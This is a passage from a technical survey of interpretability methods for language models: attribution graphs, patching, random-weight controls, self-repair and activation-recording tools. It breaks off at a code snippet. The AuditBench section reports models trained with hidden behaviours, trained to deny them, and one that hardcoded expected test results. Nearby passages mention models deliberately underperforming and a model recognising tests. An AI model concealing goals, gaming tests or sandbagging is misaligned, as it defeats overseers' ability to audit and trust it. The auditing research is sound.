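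*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the ordinary graphs to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that also processes images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed when a base model became a reasoning model. In one case, the model writes "Wait" before reconsidering its answer. New features that promote such words contribute most to this output, but earlier words of the same kind also contribute, which is consistent with induction in the base model.

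Better transcoders should leave less of the computation in error nodes, but the gains can be small. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four types of transcoder on 100 prompts, using two scores for how much of the graph runs through features instead of errors. The paper's new type scored highest on both, and beat a version that fixes the number of active features in each layer by 0.04 on one score and 0.008 on the other. The type that came second on one score had the worst reconstruction, but it was allowed 452 active features per token instead of 360. The scores are comparable only between transcoders with about the same number of active features.

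Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, so most people will use a published one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a service on Neuronpedia that produces a graph for the smaller Gemma model within seconds. The open library behind it, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users change a feature's strength and see how the output changes.

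### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Computation for one prompt | Contrasting prompt? | Main things it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | One forward pass | No, but a second possible answer helps | Components that act through later ones |
| Activation patching | One forward pass per cell | Usually | Whatever the two prompts share, and how components connect |
| Sensitivity heat map | One forward and one backward pass | No | The effects of large changes |
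| LM Transparency Tool | One forward pass | No | Why the model preferred one answer to another |
| InTraVisTo | One forward pass | No | Whether a long vector matters for the answer |
| Attribution graph | About one backward pass per active feature, after training a transcoder | No | Why heads attend where they do, inactive features, and anything inside an error node |

An ordinary attribution graph would probably be a poor choice for the sentence about Mary and John, although it is the most elaborate method in the table. The late heads matter because of where they attend, and the graph would probably connect the first " Mary" to the output without explaining why the heads attended to it rather than to " John". Patching the heads' attention patterns is a better way to find out, and it needs no transcoder. For the acronym, where the model has to combine letters from several words, an attribution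 graph shows intermediate steps that a head grid or a patching heat map would not identify.

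## Checking what a view suggests

The patching maps and attention patterns for the sentence about Mary and John suggest that GPT-2 small detects which name has occurred twice and outputs the other one. Before treating this interpretation of the pictures as a fact about the model, a researcher should write down what else would follow from it, try prompts designed to make those predictions fail, run the same analysis where the pattern shouldn't appear, and then intervene on the model.

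### From a pattern to a claim

The prediction has to be made before the result is seen, because it's easy to make an explanation fit a known result. It also has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "If the right name also occurs twice, the model will choose the wrong one much more often." A vague claim like "The late heads do something with names" is compatible with almost any result. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims.

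In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) derived this prediction from their circuit and tested it by adding a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". In the control prompts, the added sentence repeated the wrong name.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Share of prompts where the wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
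| Extra sentence with the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence with the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would confuse the model. But the model still preferred the right name on about three quarters of the difficult prompts, so it must do more than spot repeated names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand these cases, and that someone could have thought of the prompts without knowing the circuit. Identifying which heads are responsible also requires an intervention, because a model that spotted repeats with entirely different heads might make the same mistakes on this test.

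Good test prompts for a feature separate a word from its meaning. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding SAE features that match a concept, and gives two examples from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A feature with a label about plants was also strongly active on a passage in which "plant" meant a factory, so it responds at least partly to the word itself. Another feature, which seemed to be about heroes, was active for Harry Potter but not for Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it is probably specific to characters from entertainment franchises.

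Which control to run depends on which rival explanation seems most likely.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions in the same activation space | Any direction would show a pattern |
| The same text with its words shuffled | Only the choice of words matters, not their order |
| The same model with random weights | The pattern comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |
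| Other sets of heads, equally large and equally damaging to remove | Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |

### Patterns in untrained models

People often skip the control with random weights, although it takes little effort and can show that an apparent finding is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they analysed the scans with the standard statistics of the time, some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

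The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model that has random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 50 components in each of 12 layers should produce about 30 such correlations by chance. A stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of tests, would remove them.

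Another problem is that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment to some extent from the random model's activations, presumably because even random layers preserve some information about which words the text contains. If a classifier can read a property from a trained model's activations, the useful measure is how much better it does there than on the random model's.

SAE features have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they had replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then computed fuzz scores, an automatic measure of label quality.

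In the largest model, the scores for versions with trained and random weights overlapped, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The scoring method does work to some extent, because scores fell to near chance when the trained model received noise in place of its token embeddings. Random weights also changed the scores more in the smallest models.

Trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens a feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features still mostly responded to one or a few. A feature that responds to several wordings of the same idea is therefore more likely to come from training than one that responds to a single word wherever it appears, since a model that has learned nothing could also have the second kind. Anyone can make this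 comparison for Pythia, because its weights from before training are public.

### One neuron with three meanings

Even in a trained model, the passages that most activate a neuron can suggest a meaning that does not hold for other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and kept one final-layer vector per sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron.

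The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from novels were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had seen only one of these sets would probably have been confident about what the neuron does.

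To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
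| Randomly drawn sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that people don't simply see patterns everywhere. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences isn't evidence that a neuron is special. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the collection. Some of the patterns came from the annotators. One found a pattern in 56% of sets, while another reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

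A few directions did keep their meaning. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within one collection, 23 to 30% of token-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, though chance alone would produce almost none. The study covers sentence vectors in a single older model, so the percentages may not apply to individual tokens in a current one.

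A more varied corpus should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent behaviour means more on The Pile, a corpus that combines many smaller datasets, but concedes that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. According to Li and colleagues, the examples on Neuronpedia's pages for the Gemma 2 features they used come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A feature's rarer uses may hardly appear in a sample of that size. It's worth testing a label on some computer code, a dialogue and a news report before trusting it.

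### Heads that take over

Interventions can also mislead, most often when removing a component appears to do nothing. The name mover L9H9 contributes most of the logit difference in the sentence about Mary and John, as measured by direct logit attribution. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues found that eight backup heads had taken over. These heads contribute little in the intact model and copy the name when the name movers are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts and measured a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

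This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, isn't specific to one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can make another compensate during factual recall. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the effect.

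Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and for some tokens the model did better without the head. No fixed correction can therefore recover a head's true importance.

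Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup head. Removing a head often makes the last residual-stream vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair. They examined one Pythia head on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. Setting the output to zero is the simplest way to remove a head, but it can distort the result more than replacing the output does.

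According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10, which normally lower the score of the right name, explain 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. They suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they suppress the right name less when the name movers aren't promoting it.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups. For every remaining head u, they compare the effect of removing it before and after removing a chosen set S:

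score of u = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is present.

A dormant backup head gets a high score, and an irrelevant head gets a score near zero. When the name movers were removed, a known backup outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. As a control, removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, no better than guessing. The method only works if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first, and it still ranks some unrelated heads near the top.

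An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, partly because removing components one at a time can hide what they do together. GPT-2 small still handled the task well after losing any one of its later MLPs, but failed completely when all of them were removed. A large effect is better evidence that a component matters, but the damage may not be specific to the task. Removing the first MLP of GPT-2 small, for example, damages almost everything the model does. Measuring the loss on unrelated text helps check for this.

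Whole circuits have the same problem, because a circuit can match the model's behaviour and still leave out much of what the model could use. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference by themselves. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a mismatch between the circuit and the full model, they found some that left the two 3.09 logits apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

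### Methods that fail together

When one method might mislead, researchers can check its result with a second. Nanda warns that this helps less if both methods fail for the same reason, and advises researchers to keep track of which techniques do. For instance, activation patching may fail in much the same way as ablation.

Suppose ablation and patching each miss one in five important heads. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same head only once in 25 cases. But if both miss it because a backup takes over, the second method will miss nearly every head that the first one missed, so a negative result from the second adds almost no evidence that the head doesn't matter.

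For example, Heap and colleagues computed both fuzz and detection scores for feature labels. The detection scores were about as similar between trained and random models as the fuzz scores were, so doing well on both is little more evidence for a feature than doing well on one. The logit lens and the J-lens also share a weakness, since both miss concepts that have no token of their own. Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs both hold the final normalisation fixed, so neither shows how removing a component would change the normalisation's divisor.

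*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a useful way to choose a second method. The main problem with classifiers and SAEs is that many explanations fit the same data, while the main problem with ablation and patching is redundancy, since several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the behaviour. It is therefore more useful to check a claim based on feature labels with an intervention than with another set of labels, and to check a claim based on patching with new prompts than with an ablation.

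Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. For example, a large direct contribution combined with a small ablation effect, as in L9H9, is a good reason to look for a backup head.

### Do the views help the people who use them?

People may enjoy using a view that doesn't help them reach correct answers, or they may reach correct answers with it but save no time. User studies of interpretability tools don't always measure all three of enjoyment, accuracy and speed.

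Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students, all of whom had done some research on language models and knew at least a little about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool on ten questions, with average ratings from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and all said they would use it again.

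That is good evidence that the students liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group using an ordinary feature browser. Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took. They also note that the guided task was designed to demonstrate the tool's main functions and may not resemble real research.

Kim and colleagues' study of feature labels measured correctness, but it compared people against fixed score thresholds, so it can't show whether their interface helped more than another would.

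The most extensive controlled comparison here used AI agents instead of people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. The agent wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

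With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under study continued them as plain text outside the chat format. Without the second model's openings, plain-text continuation did no better than chat.

SAE features and the logit lens provided little benefit overall. Five tools that access model internals did help on the easiest group of models, with an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the models most strongly trained against confessing, the agent performed slightly worse on average with these tools.

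Using internals made a difference in some cases, which the averages don't show. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only prompt the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced false leads that distracted the agents from questions they would otherwise have asked.

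These results are evidence against giving an agent raw lists of features or lens words, but weaker evidence about a person using a visual tool. The agent received filtered output from 50 fixed, general prompts at a single layer. A person using a lens grid can choose the prompt, compare layers and follow up on a surprising word. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect more capable agents to make better use of the same evidence.

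Anthropic's auditing experiment with natural language autoencoders gave more support for examining a model's internals, though the results were ambiguous. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data more accurately than prompting alone did.

In one auditing game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model, but four teams are too few to measure what any particular tool contributed. In another, human teams with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

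In AuditBench, chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, so it makes sense for a newcomer to spend some time prompting the model before looking inside it. None of these studies compares people who had a lens grid, attention plot, activation map or attribution graph with people who had only the model's inputs and outputs, and none shows that people reach an answer faster with such a view.

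## What is hard to build, and where tools fall short early on

At the start of an investigation, a researcher often has one prompt on which a model did something odd and no idea which layer or token to look at. A tool suits this stage if it accepts that prompt, works on that model, returns results within seconds, doesn't depend on a component that someone has to train first, and helps the researcher decide where to look. The main views differ a lot on these points.

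| View | Any prompt? | Needed beforehand | Waiting time | What it narrows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Yes | Nothing, but it fails on some models | Seconds | Token and layer |
| J-lens | Yes | A fitted matrix for each layer | Seconds | Token and layer |
| Attention patterns | Yes | Nothing | Seconds per head | Little, because there are so many heads |
| Map of activations | No, it takes many texts | Nothing | Minutes | Groups of texts |
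| Text coloured by features | Yes | An SAE for that layer, with labels | Seconds | Tokens and features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | Two models trained from copies of the studied one | Seconds per token | Little, because the user picks the token |
| Direct logit attribution | Yes, for a question about one next token | Nothing | Seconds | Heads and MLPs that act directly |
| Activation patching | Only with a matching second prompt | Nothing | Seconds to hours | Token, layer and head |
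| Attribution graph | Yes, if it is short | Transcoders for all layers | Seconds to minutes | Features at particular tokens |

The logit lens and direct logit attribution come closest to meeting all the requirements, but both have gaps where a newcomer most needs help. The logit lens is unreliable in the early layers and often in the middle ones, and direct logit attribution misses attention heads that affect the output through later heads. Most views that give more readable results depend on a component that has to be trained.

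None of these views works on a model available only through an API, because such services return text and perhaps a few probabilities, but no activations. Outside researchers are therefore limited to models with public weights.

### Components that someone has to train

Fitting a J-lens is the least demanding of these jobs, but it still takes too long to do while a user waits. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a demonstration page for the method, treats fitting as a batch job on a GPU. It suggests using about 100 prompts for a first lens, compared with 1,000 for the released lenses.

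SAEs take more work, and people often publish them for only one layer of a model. Each of the 14 SAEs in Lin and Chanin's June 2026 list covers a single layer, so anyone studying a different layer has to look elsewhere or train one. Neuronpedia listed 43 models on its front page in November 2026, but a listed model may not have every view. In August, Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* page, which covers a small model, had an SAE for layer 11 and a panel of attention heads, but users couldn't search the SAE's features by running their own text through the model.

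If the behaviour occurs in several models, it makes sense to pick the one with the widest range of existing interpretability tools and data. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because it has public SAEs, transcoders, attention-head data and a natural language autoencoder.

Much of this problem would disappear if single neurons were readable, since every transformer already has them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neural networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, he puts the figure at roughly 90%, based on a preliminary audit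 that looks at each end of a neuron's range separately.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these numbers don't show a like-for-like improvement from 1.7% to 90%. Nanda objects that one may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. That is a serious problem for proving a model safe, but less so for a first look, where a mostly correct label can still help in choosing what to test. The BERT neurons with several apparent meanings are a reason to do that testing. Neuronpedia has since added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so newcomers can try this approach without training anything.

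### A terabyte of attention

GPT-2 small's activations for a paragraph fit easily in a laptop's memory. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers is a different matter. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version has these dimensions. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, a text of 10,000 tokens produces the following:

| What to store | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
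| Residual stream after every layer | 80 × 10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 13 GB |
| Neuron activations | 80 × 10,000 × 28,672 × 2 bytes | 46 GB |
| All attention patterns | 80 × 64 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes | 1,024 GB |
| Attention from the last token only | 80 × 64 × 10,000 × 2 bytes | 0.1 GB |
| The ten largest weights in every row | 80 × 64 × 10,000 × 10 × 6 bytes | 3 GB |

The model's own weights take about 140 GB, so storing the residual stream is no great burden. The attention patterns are about 80 times as large, and leaving out the masked half still leaves half a terabyte. (The last row allows two bytes for each weight and four for its place in the table.)

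Fast attention code avoids this problem by never storing the patterns. For each query, it goes through the keys in small blocks and keeps only three running quantities: the highest score m, the sum of e^(score − m), and the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its own e^(score − m). If a later block contains a higher score, the code rescales both sums. At the end it divides the second sum by the first, which gives exactly the same output as the full table but leaves no record of the individual weights.

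A tool that needs attention patterns can switch to slower code that builds the table, but at 10,000 tokens a single layer's table takes 12.8 GB. It is better to save the queries and keys and compute a pattern only when the user asks for it. In Llama 3 70B, the queries for all layers take 13 GB, and the keys take 1.6 GB because each group of eight heads shares one set of keys. Computing one head's pattern takes about 13 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second.

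Files that a browser loads need to be smaller still. The published code for HeadVis stores attention in sparse form, and Luger and colleagues recommend keeping only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. This works well for heads that concentrate their attention on a few tokens, but it can discard most of the pattern when a head spreads its attention over thousands.

### Getting activations out of a fast engine

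Inference engines, the programs that run large models fastest, make activations hard to reach. Two of the leading open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that disabling features that were programmable during a model's development makes the model much cheaper to run.

Speed matters because some behaviours may occur only in large models. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a plug-in for recording activations in vLLM, cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs that a trillion-parameter Kimi model recognised when someone was testing it. They didn't find these signs in smaller models.

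Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. To train a sparse autoencoder on it, the company needed the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 TB after compression. Collecting this at 100 tokens per second would have taken 347 days, so the engineers modified the inference engine SGLang, whose shortcuts each complicate recording.

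| What the engine does | Why this complicates recording |
|---|---|
| Joins tokens from many requests into one long list | The recorder has to work out which text each vector belongs to |
| Splits long prompts into chunks | The activations for one text arrive in several pieces |
| Spreads each layer over eight GPUs | A single GPU may hold only part of the result |
| Replays a prepared sequence of GPU operations | A hook can't easily decide during the run whether to save something |

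Goodfire avoided two of these problems. It saved the residual stream only after each MLP's contribution, where the GPUs have already combined their results. It also ran the model only on finished texts, so it didn't need the prepared sequences, which mainly speed up the generation of new tokens.

Copying activations straight to the computer's main memory would have stalled the model, so the modified engine first copies them to spare GPU memory. A separate process then moves them off the GPU while the model keeps running. Another process sorts the vectors by text, labels each with its token and writes them to disk. This setup recorded 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in about six hours.

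The pipeline is impressive engineering, but it collects training data for one layer, and answering most of a newcomer's early questions requires seeing several layers and attention patterns quickly. Goodfire did, however, build on the same modifications to adjust SAE features while the model was reasoning.

#### interp-engine and vLLM-Lens

*interp-engine* comes closer to what early exploration needs. Lin released it in August (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026) as the software behind Neuronpedia's own tools. It runs on vLLM by default and offers 34 standard hook points with the same names in every supported architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. According to Lin, vLLM alone gives access only to the residual stream. A diagram of each architecture shows where each hook point is and provides the code for reading it. Another page estimates which GPU a model and set of hook points will need.

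Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for open models, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of the J-lens on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster with the same outputs. A single user would probably notice a speedup closer to seven times, because throughput measures everything an engine processes, often for many requests at once.

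Lin checked interp-engine's accuracy by comparing its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Transformers. He found several incorrect outputs in the other engines, which he says he helped fix. He doesn't list them in the announcement, so it's unclear whether they could have affected published findings. The comparison scripts are public.

*vLLM-Lens* reports its speed test in more detail. The test generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. The paper acknowledges that the plug-in had been tuned on the same computers, and that an upcoming version of nnsight, a rival library, roughly matches it on one GPU. Like Goodfire's pipeline, the plug-in records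 only the residual stream, while *vLLM Hook* also covers attention patterns.

Speed matters little for one forward pass on a 30-token prompt in a small model, so a slow library with more hook points is the better choice. The faster engines are worth the extra effort when the model is too large for one GPU, or when the behaviour appears only after the model has generated thousands of tokens.

### Mistakes that still produce plausible pictures

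A bug in code that records and averages activations may not cause a crash or obvious nonsense in the output, as bugs often do, because a vector from the wrong layer looks much like one from the right layer.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* is a collection of lenses for an open model at 24 points in its training. Its author got the conventions right only after four failed attempts. Every version, including the failed ones, produced plausible numbers and sensible differences between tokens.

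| Convention | What Anthropic's method requires | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "layer ℓ" | The state leaving the layer | Using the state entering it gives the lens for the neighbouring layer |
| End point of the derivative | The second-to-last layer | The lens measures the effect on a different state |
| Positions to include | All but the first few and the last | The last position adds little beyond a state's effect on itself |
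| Averaging | Within each prompt, then over prompts | Long prompts count for more than short ones |

Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. Nobody had published one for Olmo 3, so the comparison had to use a Qwen model. The lens fitted with the wrong definition of a layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, which could pass for random variation. The lens from the corrected code reached 0.9984. On Olmo 3, lenses fitted on two separate sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987, so 0.96 was probably too low to be random variation, but knowing that requires measuring the variation.

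Cosine similarity can mislead here for another reason. A nudge to the residual stream reaches later layers partly unchanged, because each layer only adds to the stream. The lens matrix is therefore the identity matrix plus whatever the layers contribute:

J = I + (J − I).

The identity part is the same for every model, including an untrained one. The similarity between a randomly initialised Olmo and the fully trained one was 0.509 with the identity part and 0.008 without it. The uncorrected measure would therefore greatly underestimate how much the lens changed during training.

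These mistakes are also relevant to the failed GPT-2 replication of the J-lens. In *J-Lens*, the experimenter had to check the derivatives with 64-bit numbers, because GPT-2's late-layer vectors are so long that small changes are lost at 32 bits. That check and the one with the identity matrix are sound, but code with all four of the Olmo mistakes could pass both, because they test the derivatives and the final readout, not which layers and positions go into the average. Comparing the result with a lens fitted by Anthropic's own code would test those choices too.

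Leftover hooks can cause similarly quiet errors, and in TransformerLens those marked as permanent survive even the usual clean-up command. Several cheap checks catch different kinds of mistake:

| Check | Mistakes it can catch |
|---|---|
| The logit lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output | A missing normalisation or the wrong unembedding |
| Attention rows add up to one, with nothing on later tokens | Recording scores before softmax, or swapping rows and columns |
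| Two prompts with the same beginning have the same activations there, up to rounding | Attaching vectors to the wrong token or text |
| Small real changes match the computed derivatives | Errors in the backward pass |
| The code reproduces a published result on some model | Wrong conventions for layers, positions and averages |

### One picture of the whole state

Newcomers often want to see a model's entire internal state at once. One of them, posting on an online forum, had never seen such an image for a large model and made one for Llama-2-7B. The attention matrices are on the left, with one row for each of the 32 layers. On the right, rows for the residual stream alternate with rows for the MLP activations. The maker tried it on prompts such as "2+2=" and concluded that it was pretty but probably not very useful for interpretability.

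The doubt seems justified. The program kept only the largest value in each group of neighbouring numbers to fit the activations into an image 1,000 pixels wide. Neighbouring coordinates of the residual stream have no special connection, so the groups are arbitrary. Taking the largest value also hides strongly negative ones. With a single colour scale, the first token's very large coordinates could make everything else look dim.

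The more useful overviews show one number per component, chosen to answer a question. For GPT-2 small, the 12 × 12 grid shows each head's direct logit attribution. The same grid for an 80-layer model with 64 heads per layer has 5,120 cells, which still fit on a screen. HeadVis's scatter plot of heads is similarly manageable.

Such a view also needs a way to move from overview to detail. BertViz, described by Vig, provides this for attention by showing it at three scales. *Has anyone experimented with Dodrio* is a forum question about Dodrio, a tool that combines a summary of each head's role with views comparing the head's attention to the grammar and meaning of a sentence. Tufanov and colleagues criticised earlier tools for showing isolated parts of the process, and their own graph covers a prediction from the last layer down to single neurons. But the graph starts from one output token,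 so the user must already know which token to ask about.

### Comparing prompts of different lengths

Comparing two prompts is one of the best ways to narrow down a search, but current tools make it easy only when the tokens line up. If the prompts are "He wrote to the central bank" and "He wrote a letter to the central bank", subtracting one grid from the other column by column compares " bank" in the first with " the" in the second. Activation patching has the same problem, because the user has to specify which position to copy from.

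A program could pair the two occurrences of " bank" by matching identical tokens, as software for comparing documents does. But the second one is two positions later and has more words before it, so some of the difference in activations would have nothing to do with the letter. A third sentence with two different extra words, such as "He wrote again today to the central bank", would give an idea of how much.

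This fails when the wording is completely different, as it can be in two requests for the same computer program. The researcher can still compare matching positions, such as the end of each request or the last token before the answer. That takes only a few lines of code but discards everything in between.

Another approach is to summarise a whole stretch of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes turn-averaged SAEs, which take the residual stream averaged over one user or assistant turn as input. If 100 features are active at each token, a 500-token turn has 50,000 feature activations to read, whereas a turn-averaged SAE with the same number of active features produces 100 for the whole turn. Turns of any length produce lists in the same format, although the researchers didn't test the method for comparing prompts.

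A turn-averaged SAE was trained on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared turn-averaged features with ordinary ones on many turns. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the turn-averaged features and 95% of the time from the ordinary ones, which often reveal exact words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn in 77% of cases. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result, and a language model's preference doesn't prove that the description is correct. The method also needs its own SAE, and the average doesn't show which token mattered.

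### Long texts

Long conversations are difficult for every view that draws one column per token. A lens grid for 10,000 tokens and 80 layers has 800,000 cells. If a screen shows 20 tokens and 30 layers, the user has to look at more than 1,300 screens to see the whole grid. A single attention pattern over the same tokens has 100 million entries, enough to fill 48 full-HD screens at one pixel each.

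Luger and colleagues would like to see work on HeadVis for long texts. They note that researchers have paid less attention to heads that regularly attend over long distances. Such heads may matter for how a system prompt keeps influencing the assistant throughout a conversation.

A plausible design would start with whole turns. For a conversation of 20 turns, a program could add up each head's attention from the tokens of one turn to the tokens of another and divide by the number of attending tokens. This would reduce the 10,000 × 10,000 table to 20 × 20, and the user could expand one cell at a time. The program would have to leave out the first token, or the attention sink would dominate the column for the opening turn. The sum would also hide a single important token in a long turn, so the table should show the largest weight as well.

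### Linking heads, features and positions

Researchers often need a second view to follow up on what they see in the first. A researcher who sees an unexpected word in a lens grid will want to know which heads wrote to that position, which tokens those heads attended to and which features were active there. Currently, this usually means opening several tools, re-entering the prompt and checking that the tools number layers and tokens the same way.

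Such links proved useful in HeadVis. To trace why a head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", Luger and colleagues selected two tokens and ranked every head by its attention between them. They could also type in their own sentences. The public release in May 2026 included neither function.

Users can add custom sentences if they write a server. The headvis repository contains an unfinished program for this, with an exact description of the data it should return. The repository describes six server functions, none of which ranks heads for a chosen pair of tokens. Anthropic doesn't maintain the repository or accept contributions, so any improvement has to come from someone else's version.

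Neuronpedia's hosted version doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Neuronpedia announced updates to HeadVis in July 2026, but in August the panel for the small Qwen model still let users find a head only by sorting on one of four precomputed scores or by choosing a layer and head number. Users could not enter a prompt or rank heads for a pair of tokens.

The same panel lists attention heads in only 6 of the model's 24 layers, every fourth one. At eight heads per layer, that makes 48 heads instead of 192. The other layers probably use linear attention, which needs less compute and never computes a table of weights between tokens. If so, no interface could show an attention pattern for those layers.

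### Whether quick plots are enough

Some of these gaps look less serious to anyone who can write a little code. With the model and recording from the beginning, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by their attention from " mat" to " cat" takes a few lines:

```python
import torch

q, k = 6, 2        # positions of " mat" and " cat"
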